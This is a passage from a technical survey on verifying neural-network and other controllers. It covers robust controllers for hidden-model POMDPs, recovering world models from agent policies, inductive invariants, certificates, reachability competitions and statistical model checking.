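A hidden-model POMDP is a finite family of environments with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities and rewards. One of them is the real environment, and nobody knows which. A controller's robust value is its lowest score across the family.

Galesloot and colleagues, who introduced these models, illustrate them with an agent that has to cross a small grid without hitting an obstacle. The agent can detect an obstacle in its own row but cannot observe its own position, and wind sometimes pushes it south. The obstacle may be in any of three places. A controller optimized for one of these places hits the obstacle at least once, on average, in at least one of the other two. A controller with two memory states can use them to infer where the obstacle is, which keeps its chance of a hit to at most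 about 2 per cent in all three environments.

Another test used a larger problem of this type, with 12,000 environments. Several methods each computed a controller from the same ten environments. A verification program then calculated each controller's worst score, first in those ten and then in all 12,000. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Worst of the ten | Worst of all 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
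| Repeatedly improve the controller in whichever of the ten it does worst | −149 | −220 |
| Improve its average score over the ten | −173 | −230 |
| Solve each of the ten separately and keep the most robust solution | −180 | −284 |

The worst score in 12,000 environments cannot be better than the worst in ten of them, so adding the other environments could not raise the worst scores. They fell by 71, 57 and 104 points, amounts that were not certain in advance. The program calculated the scores from the models, so neither sampling error nor a change in the controller can explain the drop.

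When Galesloot and colleagues gave their method access to the whole family of environments, the worst score improved to −206. But more environments did not always help within the one-hour time limit. In two of their six test problems, controllers computed from ten environments had, on average, a slightly or clearly better worst case than those computed from the full family.

In a given state, an action often has the same effect in many environments in the family. To calculate a robust value, the program groups these environments together and searches the groups for the worst case, rather than going through the environments one by one. This lets it handle more than 130,000 environments.

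Hudák and colleagues built a robust version of LEXPOP around this search. It starts with a few training environments. After each round of training and extraction, it finds the environment in which the extracted controller does worst and adds it to the training set. In a drone problem with 3,200 environments, the extracted controllers reached the target with a probability of 0.59 in their worst environment, averaged over the middle half of ten runs. The method of Galesloot and colleagues scored 0.01, but Hudák and colleagues had to restrict it to a single memory state because it was so slow. Galesloot's method did better than LEXPOP on two smaller problems.

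LEXPOP also showed gaps between performance in the training environments and worst-case performance across the whole family. In one obstacle-avoidance problem with 7,056 environments, the gap widened as the network improved. These gaps are harder to interpret than the drops in the table because they compare a network with a controller extracted from it. Hudák and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the controller's limited memory, since a version of the extraction network without that limit matched the original network in the training environments.

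The choice of training environments also mattered. When Hudák and colleagues added random environments instead of worst cases in the drone problem, training became unstable and the gap became very large. Galesloot and colleagues found that random selection was nearly as good as worst-case selection in a family of 140 environments, but much worse in a family of about 131,000. We would expect this if failures are concentrated in a few environments. Suppose a controller fails in 5 of 3,200 environments. Twenty random draws would have about a 3 per cent chance of including any of those five, whereas the worst-case search finds one immediately.

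A robust value holds for every environment in the family, including those not used in training. If the real environment is outside the family, the guarantee does not apply.

### Recovering the environment from the controller

In these experiments, the environment models come from outside the controller. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an outside model is not always necessary, because the choices of a sufficiently capable and general agent already contain a model of its environment. Anyone with the agent's complete transition function could extract that model and use it to predict the closed loop.

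Their theorem concerns agents that receive a goal as an extra input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach state s, take action a there, and be in state s′ at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities do not change over time, and every state can lead to every other.
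- The agent observes the full state and chooses its actions deterministically.
- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.2, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. It shrinks as the agent becomes able to achieve longer goals.

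Suppose we want to estimate how often action a in state s leads to s′. We offer the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to return to s and take action a ten times. One goal succeeds if s′ follows at most r times, and the other if s′ follows more than r times. The goals begin with different actions, so the agent's first action shows which one it has chosen.

If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes in ten trials is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most r" when r is 3 or more. The switch at 3 gives an estimate of 3/10. Nobody has to run the ten trials, because the estimate depends only on the agent's first action. If the agent is not optimal, the switch may come somewhat earlier or later, and the error bound allows for this.

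Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's third assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed the second assumption. The theorem still holds, with a larger error, for agents that choose actions at random or observe the state only partly, provided δ is below ½. But the goals must refer to the environment's true states. If they refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the environment, as in the extreme case where every state produces the same observation.

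The theorem does not apply to the one-bit robot, because the robot has no goal input. No other procedure could recover its environment either, because the same table lets it patrol a corridor of any length. Richens and colleagues prove a similar negative result for agents that are optimal only for goals concerning the next step. Such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

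### The environment of training and the environment of deployment

For agents that meet the conditions, the recovered model describes the environment in which they are competent. The procedure's only input is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Suppose an agent learned in a building where a certain door opens nine times in ten, and its owners then move it to a building where that door is locked. Its weights haven't changed, so it answers the either-or questions the same way, and the procedure still returns 0.9. Similarly, the Sokoban network's plan-extension kernels would still encode the rules of the training levels if someone changed the game.

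The theorem implies that one policy cannot meet the competence condition in two very different environments, because the single estimate P̂ would have to be close to the true probability in each. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for any P, so the two environments could differ by at most 0.15 in any transition probability. An agent that moves to an environment that differs by more than this must fail the competence condition there, so the theorem no longer applies.

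Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts competently according to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is right. Their procedure then recovers the agent's model. An interpretability researcher could find where the agent is mistaken by comparing this model with measurements, which would still have to come from the new building.

Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Transition probabilities alone are not enough. If two variables always change together, an agent may not be able to tell from these probabilities which one influences the other. It can achieve its goals without knowing this, but the direction of influence becomes important when someone in a new environment sets one of the variables by hand.

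The recovered model can be inaccurate for rare events even when training and deployment match. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the bound with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of 0.0015, which is 15 times that probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent does not have to learn such transitions. The model might therefore omit a brake failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, although over a long enough run that failure could determine whether the robot crashes.

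### Guarantees from an incomplete model

Engineers rarely have a complete model of the environment, but they can prove statements of the form "if the environment satisfies A, the closed loop has property B". For the robot, A could be "the corridor has at least two cells and the sensor is always right", and B could be "the robot never drives into a wall". The proof covers infinitely many corridors, but not one with the glass wall, because the sensor is wrong there. Whoever installs the robot can see this limit from the stated assumption.

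Another option is to calculate results for a set of environments. If tests suggest that the sensor misses the right-hand wall between 5 and 15 per cent of the time, the formula 1/(8 − 7q) gives a range of 13.1 to 14.4 per cent for the time the robot spends in cell 5. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) uses confidence intervals in this way for systems that rely on cameras, to define a set of closed loops consistent with the data.

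The result also depends on whether the environment can change during a run. In a hidden-model POMDP, the environment is unknown but stays the same throughout a run. Robust POMDPs typically allow a different environment from the set at every step. Galesloot and colleagues consider this overly cautious for many problems, since it makes the controller prepare for an environment that keeps changing to its disadvantage. The robust model is the right one if conditions can change during a run.

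Vision is particularly hard to model because nobody can write a formula for every image a camera might take. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore replaces the camera and the perception network with a single random component that takes the true state and returns an estimate with certain probabilities. In the transition formula, this replaces O with a table of error rates. The results depend on those error rates staying the same in use, and fog or a dirty lens could easily change them.

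In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) work backwards from the requirement that the whole system be safe. They leave the perception network out of the analysis and use a program to calculate what its outputs would have to be like to meet that requirement. The program searches for the weakest such assumption, which allows every sequence of outputs compatible with safety and excludes the rest. They applied the method to an autonomous aircraft with a complex perception network.

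For the robot in the five-cell corridor, which starts in cell 2 facing right, we can work out by hand the weakest assumption that prevents collisions. The robot can enter cell 5 only by moving right and cell 1 only by moving left, so in an end cell it always faces the wall. If the sensor reports the wall, the robot moves away, and if not, it drives into it. In the three middle cells both directions are free, so the robot can't collide there even if the sensor is wrong every time. The weakest assumption is therefore that the sensor reports "wall" whenever the robot is in an end cell.

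This assumption is much weaker than "the sensor is always right", so a worse sensor can meet it. But it is sufficient only for avoiding collisions, and other properties have their own weakest assumptions. A sensor that always reported "wall" in cells 2 and 3 would satisfy it, but a robot with that sensor would never complete a patrol.

Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using their assumptions as monitors while the system runs. Because these assumptions concern sequences of outputs, a monitor can check them without information about what the camera should have seen. The robot starts in cell 2, and three reports of "clear" take it to cell 5, so the fourth report must be "wall". If it is "clear", the monitor can stop the robot before it moves.

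The monitor calculates the robot's position from the length of the corridor and the moves so far. On a slippery floor, the robot might still be in cell 4 when the monitor calculates that it is in cell 5, and the monitor would stop it unnecessarily. Later slips could make the monitor fail to prevent a real collision. An assumption about the sensor's outputs therefore depends on an assumption about the floor. Peper and colleagues address this by also measuring how well a model's assumptions hold, so that the guarantee reflects both the behaviour calculated from the model and uncertainty about the model itself.

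## Proofs that cover every run of a known controller

Someone who has a controller's update rule and a model of its environment can sometimes prove a claim about all future time by checking a single step. The proof uses an inductive invariant, a set of joint states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. Every run therefore stays in the set forever, so if the set contains no bad states, no run ever reaches one.

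A true claim is often not an inductive invariant. The two-counter network with the four-line program never reaches line 3, but "p is not 3" is not inductive, because a state with p = 2 and c₁ = 5 satisfies it and leads to line 3 in one step. The proof also needed the condition that c₁ is 0. Finding such a condition is usually the hard part, since checking it afterwards involves only one step.

### A network whose output is always zero

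Hosseini and colleagues give an example of a very small recurrent network. At each step it receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z)

The output z starts at 0 and is also the network's memory. Suppose we want to prove that z is at most 2 after three steps.

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for each quantity from the ranges of the quantities it depends on. Here y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ lies between −2 and 1. The upper bound on z is therefore 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, which is too high to prove the claim.

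The bound is too high because the calculation treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. For y₁ to be 1, x₁ must be 0 and x₂ must be 1, and then y₂ is also 1. The calculation combines y₁ = 1 with y₂ = 0, but y₂ is 0 only when both inputs are 0.

A more careful method keeps track of how y₁ and y₂ depend on the inputs. For u between −1 and 1, ReLU(u) is at most (u + 1)/2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most

(x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = 1/2 − 3x₁/2 − x₂/2

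This is at most 1/2. The bound on z now grows by 1/2 per step, which proves the claim for up to four steps but not for five.

The exact calculation gives y₁ − y₂ as −2x₁ if x₂ is at least x₁, and as −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. Neither can be positive, so z never rises. The set "z = 0" contains the starting state and no step can leave it, so it is an inductive invariant, and the output is 0 at every step. The set of all z from 0 to 2 is also an inductive invariant, so the bound of 2 holds wherever z starts in that range.

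### Why computed sets grow

Reachability analysis calculates which states a loop can occupy at each step, given a region of starting states. The exact set often becomes too complicated to store, so most programs calculate an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the loop can reach and possibly some that it cannot. If this larger set contains no bad states, every run is safe. If it contains any, the analysis does not determine whether a real run reaches them.

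The surplus can grow at every step. Suppose each step turns a point (x, y) by 45 degrees about the origin, and the point starts in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Turning doesn't change the distance from the origin, so neither coordinate ever exceeds √2, about 1.41. But a program that stores only upright squares has to enclose the turned square in a larger upright one at each step, with sides √2 times as long. After 20 steps, the sides of the computed square are 1,024 times as long as at the start.

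A disc of radius √2 is an inductive invariant for this loop, which proves in one step that the coordinates stay below 1.5. No axis-aligned square centred on the origin is an inductive invariant for the loop.

### Searching for invariants and repeating runs

Hosseini and colleagues use two methods to analyse a fixed number of steps. One of them, bound propagation through time, passes ranges of values through the network, its memory and the environment, one step at a time. It is fast, but it can only return "true" or "unknown".

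Recursive mixed-integer linear programming describes the reachable states exactly. A solver finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU unit has a variable, either 0 or 1, that records whether the unit outputs zero or passes on its input. The constraints for step t add one more copy of the loop to those for step t − 1. For the small network, the solver finds that the largest possible z after three steps is 0.

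The two methods also work together. If bound propagation shows that the input to a ReLU unit is never negative, the solver can replace the unit with its input and does not have to consider two cases. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ is x₁ + x₂.

Hosseini and colleagues add lasso search and invariant search to check claims about all future time. A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier joint state, so it can repeat for ever. A lasso that never reaches the target disproves the claim that every run eventually does. Lasso search needs exact sets, because an over-approximation may contain repetitions that no real run makes.

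A correct search must also require that a single run visits the same state twice. The published pseudocode checks only whether the sets of possible states at two different steps overlap, which is not sufficient. Suppose a counter starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and gains 1 at each step. The number 1 is possible both at the start and after one step, but no run repeats a state, and every run eventually passes 100.

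The invariant search has two parts. One begins with the starting states and repeatedly adds the states reachable in the next step, until a step adds nothing new. The other begins with all possible states and calculates which states the loop can be in after one step, two steps and so on. If every state still possible after k steps satisfies the claim, only the first k steps from the real starting states remain to be checked.

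For example, suppose a number between 0 and 8 halves at every step, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 1 if it starts at 1. The first search never finishes, because every value it reaches (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) is new. The second finds that any number in the range is at most 4 after one step, 2 after two and 1 after three, so it only has to check the first three steps from 1.

The next table shows what each method can establish about claims that something is always true or eventually happens on every run. A "yes" means the method succeeds in some cases.

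| Method | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a fixed number of steps | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lasso search | No | No | No | Yes |
| Invariant search | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An invariant refutes "eventually" by showing that every run avoids the target for ever, which is more than a refutation needs.

### Results on simulated control tasks

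Hosseini and colleagues tested these methods on recurrent networks trained for standard simulated tasks, allowing up to 10,000 seconds per problem. In the cart-pole task, they asked whether the pole's angle always stays below a limit while the cart remains near the centre. They tried angle limits of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees and searched up to nine steps deep.

The program proved all four claims for a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, taking less than 12 seconds for each. It refuted all four for a network with one layer of 16 units, taking less than three seconds for each. For a network with one layer of 32 units, it found an invariant for the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on the 6-degree and 18-degree limits. The controller still meets those two limits, because a pole that always stays below 4.5 degrees also stays below 6 and 18. The search can therefore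 fail on a claim that follows directly from one it has already proved.

The pendulum task was to determine whether the controller eventually swings the pendulum upright from every allowed start. Bound propagation alone settled none of these problems. At a search depth of 20 steps, the exact method ran out of time on three of the four versions for a network with two layers of 10 units.

In a lunar-lander task, running time rises quickly when the program has to follow the steps one by one. The network had two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the claim was that the lander's tilt would be less than 6 degrees at a given step. The table compares the running times of an older method that unrolls the recurrent network into one large feedforward network, the recursive method alone, and the recursive method combined with bound propagation.

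| Step | Unrolled network | Recursive method | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 6 s | less than 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 7 | over 10,000 s | 148 s | 101 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the improvement over the recursive method at later steps as about an order of magnitude, but at step 10 it was a factor of 3.5 to 4.1 across the three tilt limits they tried. In another experiment, with two or four agents, the running time grew almost exponentially over horizons of up to nine steps. At that rate, nobody could check thousands of steps this way, whereas the cart-pole invariant found at the third step covers all of them.

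### Certificates

Another way to prove a long-run claim is to find a function that assigns a number to every state and whose value changes in a suitable way at each step. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls such a function a certificate. A proof rule lists the conditions the function must meet for the claim to follow.

A barrier certificate is a function of the state that proves safety. It is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every bad state, and if it is at most 0 before a step, it is still at most 0 afterwards. The states where it is at most 0 therefore form an inductive invariant. For the rotating point, x² + y² − 2 is a barrier certificate proving that the coordinates stay below 1.5.

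A Lyapunov function proves that a loop settles to a resting point. It is smallest at that point and decreases along every run that has not yet reached it. For the alarm network with hₜ₊₁ = 0.9hₜ + 0.1, the distance |1 − h| is a Lyapunov function. It shrinks by a tenth at every step, so h approaches 1 from any starting value. Ranking functions, which computer scientists use to prove that programs stop, also decrease at every step until they reach a minimum.

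For loops with random steps, the corresponding tool is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value after the next step is no greater than its current value. If a supermartingale V is never negative and is at least 1 at every bad state, the chance of ever reaching a bad state is at most the value of V at the start. If the chance were higher, the average of V over all runs would eventually exceed its starting value, which is impossible.

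For example, imagine a robot on a long walkway with a drop at position 0. At each step it moves one place away from the drop with probability 0.9 and slips one place towards it with probability 0.1. Let V at position x be (1/9)ˣ, which is 1 at the drop. The expected value after one step is

0.9 × (1/9)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ˣ⁻¹ = (1/9)ˣ × (0.1 + 0.9) = (1/9)ˣ

From position 3, the chance of ever falling is therefore at most 1/729, or about 0.14 per cent. This bound holds for all future time on an endless walkway, and the calculation involves only one step.

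### A learner and a verifier

People have traditionally designed certificates by hand, often using ideas about energy from physics. Abate describes automating this by alternating between two programs. A learner trains a neural network to satisfy the proof rule at a finite sample of states, with a penalty for each violation. A verifier then searches the whole state space for violations, using a solver that can determine whether formulas about real numbers have solutions. If it finds a violation, the learner adds that state to its sample and trains again. If the solver proves there are none, the network is a valid certificate.

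A loop that takes (x, y) to (y, −x/2) shows how this works on a small scale, with a formula in place of the neural network. Suppose the learner proposes x² + y² as a Lyapunov function. At the sampled points it decreases, from 1 to 0.25 at (1, 0) and from 2 to 1.25 at (1, 1). But the verifier finds that it stays at 1 when (0, 1) goes to (1, 0). The learner then gives y more weight and proposes x² + 2y². After one step, the value of this function is y² + x²/2, which is smaller everywhere except at the origin, so the verifier accepts the function.

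The learner can work from simulated runs alone, but the verifier needs the loop's complete rule. Extracting a controller's update rule therefore allows a kind of proof that recordings of its behaviour do not. The proof depends only on the verifier's check, not on how the learner found the certificate or whether anyone understands the resulting network.

The method works for many kinds of claim, and Abate and colleagues have released a tool for it called FOSSIL. The method also avoids dividing the state space into cells, whose number can become unmanageable. With 100 divisions per dimension, a loop with six state variables would need 10¹² cells. However, the solver's computation also grows with the size of the problem, and Abate describes scalable solutions as an acute need.

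### A gliding drone

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to prove an unbounded claim about a more realistic system. They used six differential equations to model the flight of a centimetre-scale drone shaped like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. Every half second, a neural network shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it near a straight descending path. The network is tiny, with three hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 units, and has no memory.

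Ideally, Kessler and colleagues would have proved that, from any starting state, the drone eventually comes within a certain distance of the path and stays there forever. They could not do this with the tools they had. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, does not handle differential equations. CORA, a reachability program, handles them only for a finite time. Tools for unlimited time, such as KeyMaera X, cannot handle equations as complicated as the drone's. The researchers therefore replaced the claim with two simpler ones.

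The first concerned the network alone. Kessler and colleagues used Marabou to find how far above the path the drone must be before the network is certain to make it pitch down. The distance was 46 units for the ordinary network and 30 for one trained to resist small changes in its inputs. For both networks, the drone had to be 42 units below the path before it was certain to pitch up. The drone's horizontal position ranged only from about 0.5 to 42 in the same coordinates, and they acknowledge that bounds this wide are useless in practice.

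The second claim concerned the whole loop over 20 seconds. CORA proved that the drone with the more robust network would be within 2 units of the path at the end. The computed set for the ordinary network was too wide to prove this, but Kessler and colleagues caution that the two networks may also differ in how well they learned the task.

The computed sets tended to grow exponentially, as in the rotation example. To prevent this, Kessler and colleagues simplified the equations, used time steps of 0.01 seconds and divided the starting states into small groups. Some calculations still took more than eight hours. Even then, only the starting height could vary, and the other five variables were fixed.

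Together, these results do not imply the original claim. A command to pitch down does not guarantee that the drone approaches the path, and the calculation for the whole loop ends after 20 seconds. A finite calculation can cover all time if it shows that every run from some region stays safe for k steps and then returns to that region, because the same argument then applies to the next k steps. Here the starting region had no width in five of its six dimensions, so a set of later states with any width in those dimensions could not fit inside it.

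### The 2026 competition results

Developers of reachability programs compare them every year on a shared set of problems. In the latest round, four programs attempted 12 control tasks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Every claim covered a limited time horizon, between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The controllers were feedforward networks, and only an aircraft collision-avoidance system carried anything from one step to the next, namely its previous advice to the pilot. The results therefore do not show how these programs would perform on recurrent controllers.

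Some tasks came in several versions, which made 23 problems in total. CORA, one of the four, proved the claim in 14, refuted it in 7 and left 2 undecided. To refute a claim, it searches random simulations for a violation, then confirms the violating run with reachability analysis, which accounts for numerical errors. The next table gives some of its results.

| Task | Simulated time | Result | Running time |
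|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | Proved | 3 s |
| Airplane | 2 s | Refuted | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 6 s | Proved | 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 6 s | Proved | 2 s |
| Cart-pole, fewer starting states | 10 s | Proved | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Unknown | 95 s |

The quadrotor result covers 12 state variables and a range of starting positions and speeds, so these programs can handle loops of some complexity. But the cart-pole proof covers only 40 per cent of the intended range in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6 per cent of the intended starting region. Simulated runs of the docking task looked stable, but the computed set grew too fast for CORA to prove the claim.

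The two navigation controllers have the same size and the same task, reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle. The developers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took about 180 times as long on the standard controller as on the robust one, because it had to split the starting region repeatedly. Engineers who can retrain a controller may therefore be able to make it much easier to verify, but this doesn't help an interpretability researcher who wants to understand an existing network.

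### What the proofs assume

A proof about an extracted rule applies to the network only if any difference between the rule and the network is too small to break the invariant. Suppose that, in the network whose output is always zero, the weight from x₂ to y₂ is really 0.999 and extraction rounded it to 1. If the inputs are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 at every step, y₁ − y₂ is 0.001, and z rises by that amount each time. It passes 2 at step 2,001, although the proof for the rounded rule guaranteed that it would always stay at 0.

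An invariant with some margin, such as the range from 0.05 to 0.98 for the chaotic rule 3.9x(1 − x), still holds under a small enough error.

The evidence that the rule matches the network may be only statistical. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, study networks that accept or reject strings. They use L* to build an automaton and then check it exhaustively against a specification. If the automaton accepts a forbidden string, they run the network on that string, which either confirms a real error or reveals a mistake in the automaton that they then correct. Once the automaton meets the specification, they use random strings to test whether the network accepts anything that the automaton rejects. The errors they report are therefore certain, but they could wrongly report that a network is correct.

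Sometimes a limitation in the program makes it analyse a different loop from the intended one. In the 2026 competition, a tool called immrax modelled the controllers as responding continuously, although the tasks specify that they update at fixed intervals.

Proofs also depend on the environment model. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in their simulators with piecewise-linear approximations, so their cart-pole invariants apply to the approximated cart-pole. In the collision-avoidance task, the pilot can respond to the same advice with different accelerations. For one initial climb rate, CORA proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation with the same controller if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

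Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but networks run on rounded ones, so the proofs may not hold in practice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites Jia and Rinard, who developed a way to search for inputs on which the rounded network violates a property that a verifier has proved for the exact one.

Rounding also makes results depend on the order of operations. In the 16-bit format that rounds 2,049 to 2,048, adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, but adding 1 and 1 first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. The standard file format for passing networks to verifiers does not specify this order, and parallel hardware may change it from one run to the next. A proof that allows for any rounding error up to some limit avoids the problem, provided the invariant still holds with errors that large.

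The verifier may also contain mistakes, so some verifiers, including Marabou, can produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program checks. Marabou's own checker uses rounded arithmetic. Another checker, written in the language Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but is slower.

### When the search finds no certificate

If a program fails to find a certificate, the controller may be unsafe, or it may be safe but need a kind of certificate that the program can't represent. A search restricted to upright squares would fail on the rotating point, even though a disc gives a simple proof. Abate notes that researchers have studied what certificates imply much more than whether they must exist. Unbounded properties are undecidable in general, so no search can succeed for every safe controller.

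A failed search can still leave useful partial results. The program may have proved safety for the first ten steps, which is enough if the task is that short or if something resets the loop in time. It may also have proved safety for part of the starting region, as CORA did for the cart-pole, and engineers may be able to ensure that the system always starts there. The states where the proof failed suggest where to look for a real violation.

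Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Abate describes work by Rickard and colleagues that drops the solver and uses the training samples themselves to give the certificate a probably approximately correct guarantee. This method can handle larger systems and does not require a full model, but the certificate may fail on a small fraction of cases.

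## Statistical model checking: estimating long-run behaviour from sampled runs

When engineers cannot find a proof about a closed loop, they can still use statistical model checking to estimate how often it fails. They choose a property that can be checked in a finite run, such as "the walker stays upright for 1,000 steps", and a distribution of starting states and disturbances. A program then runs the loop n times independently and reports the share of runs that have the property, with an error bound and a confidence level.

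None of this requires knowing the controller's transition function. The program only has to start the loop, advance it and check the property, so the method works equally well for the corridor robot's four-entry table and for a network with billions of weights. The result applies only to the environment and the distribution that the runs came from. The method also needs some randomness, because a deterministic loop repeats the same run whenever it starts from the same state.

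### Choosing the number of runs

Let p be the true probability that a run has the property. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed share differs from p by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to take

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For an error of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, which gives 18,445 runs. The table shows how the number of runs changes.

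| Error | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 | 1,981 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 | 49,518 |
| 0.1 points | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 | 4,951,744 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, but making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. The required number of runs does not depend on the number of joint states. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, compare this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the sample size rather than the population size.

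Hoeffding's formula requires more runs than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval needs fewer because it uses the exact probability of each possible number of failures. It excludes a failure rate only if, at that rate, the chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed, or the chance of seeing at most as many, is below δ/2. If 3 runs in 1,000 fail, the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate is 0.06 to 0.87 per cent. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that 9,701 runs are always enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, about half of Hoeffding's number.

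For the same data, the usual textbook interval, which approximates the error by a bell curve, would be −0.04 to 0.64 per cent. It includes impossible negative rates and leaves out some plausible high ones. After 1,000 runs without a failure, it shrinks to the single point 0, although those runs cannot prove that failure is impossible. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. Textbook intervals are not sound, yet many programs use them. Five of the eight existing programs that let the user fix the number of runs used a sound method by default, compared with only two of the ten that set the number automatically.

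Averages are harder to estimate than probabilities, because a rare run with a very large value can dominate them. In an example from Budde and colleagues, textbook 95 per cent intervals computed from 500 runs each contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time. A sound interval requires a limit on how much one run can contribute, which follows from limiting the number of steps and the amount each step can add.

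Checking several properties also takes more runs. With 20 independent properties, each checked at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one interval is wrong can be as high as 64 per cent. To limit this, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, divide the permitted chance of error among the intervals. With 20 properties, each gets δ = 0.0025, and Hoeffding's formula then requires about 33,400 runs instead of 18,445. The same runs can be used for all 20 properties.

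### Wald's sequential test

Budde and colleagues warn that it is unsound to sample until the interval looks narrow enough, even with exact intervals, because the decision to stop then depends on the same data as the estimate. A lucky series of early runs can end the sampling too soon.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows early stopping without this problem, but it only chooses between two failure rates. Suppose engineers would accept a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and want to reject a rate of 1 per cent. After each run, the test updates a ratio R, the probability of the results so far under the higher rate divided by their probability under the lower rate. R starts at 1. A failure is ten times as likely under the higher rate, so it multiplies R by 10. A clean run multiplies R by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.

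To keep the chance of error at about 5 per cent in either direction, the test accepts the controller when R falls to 1/19 and rejects it when R reaches 19. If no run fails, R reaches 1/19 after 326 runs. The test rejects the controller if two of the first 185 runs fail, so it usually rejects a bad controller quickly.

If the true failure rate lies between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the test may give either answer. Engineers have to choose the two rates so that they can tolerate a wrong answer when the true rate falls between them. The test also doesn't estimate the failure rate.

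### From 1,000 steps to a million

If a controller completes 3,000 runs of 1,000 steps each without a failure, the formula for a PAC guarantee lets us be 95 per cent confident that it fails in at most 0.1 per cent of such runs.

This bound is less reassuring for a controller that has to work for a million steps. Assume that failures occur at a constant rate per step. A million steps then amount to 1,000 runs placed end to end, and a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per run gives a failure chance of

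1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The 3,000 clean runs are therefore compatible with a controller that would probably fail before the millionth step.

The assumption of a constant rate may also be wrong. If a failure occurs only after step 1,000, no number of shorter runs would reveal it, as with the network that first raises its alarm at step 29. Such a failure might come from a slow drift in the hidden state, or from a part of the environment that the controller reaches only late in a run.

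Longer runs avoid the assumption about the rate but take more computation. Three clean runs of a million steps contain as many steps as the 3,000 short ones, and they bound the chance of failure within a million steps at 63 per cent, the same figure as before. Lowering this bound to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 clean runs of a million steps, or 3 billion steps. At 10,000 steps a second, that would take about three and a half days.

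Knowing the transition function can justify the extrapolation, which short runs alone cannot do. If an engineer can show that the joint state after 1,000 steps has the same distribution as at the start, for example because the controller and the environment both reset, then a long run is a series of independent short ones.
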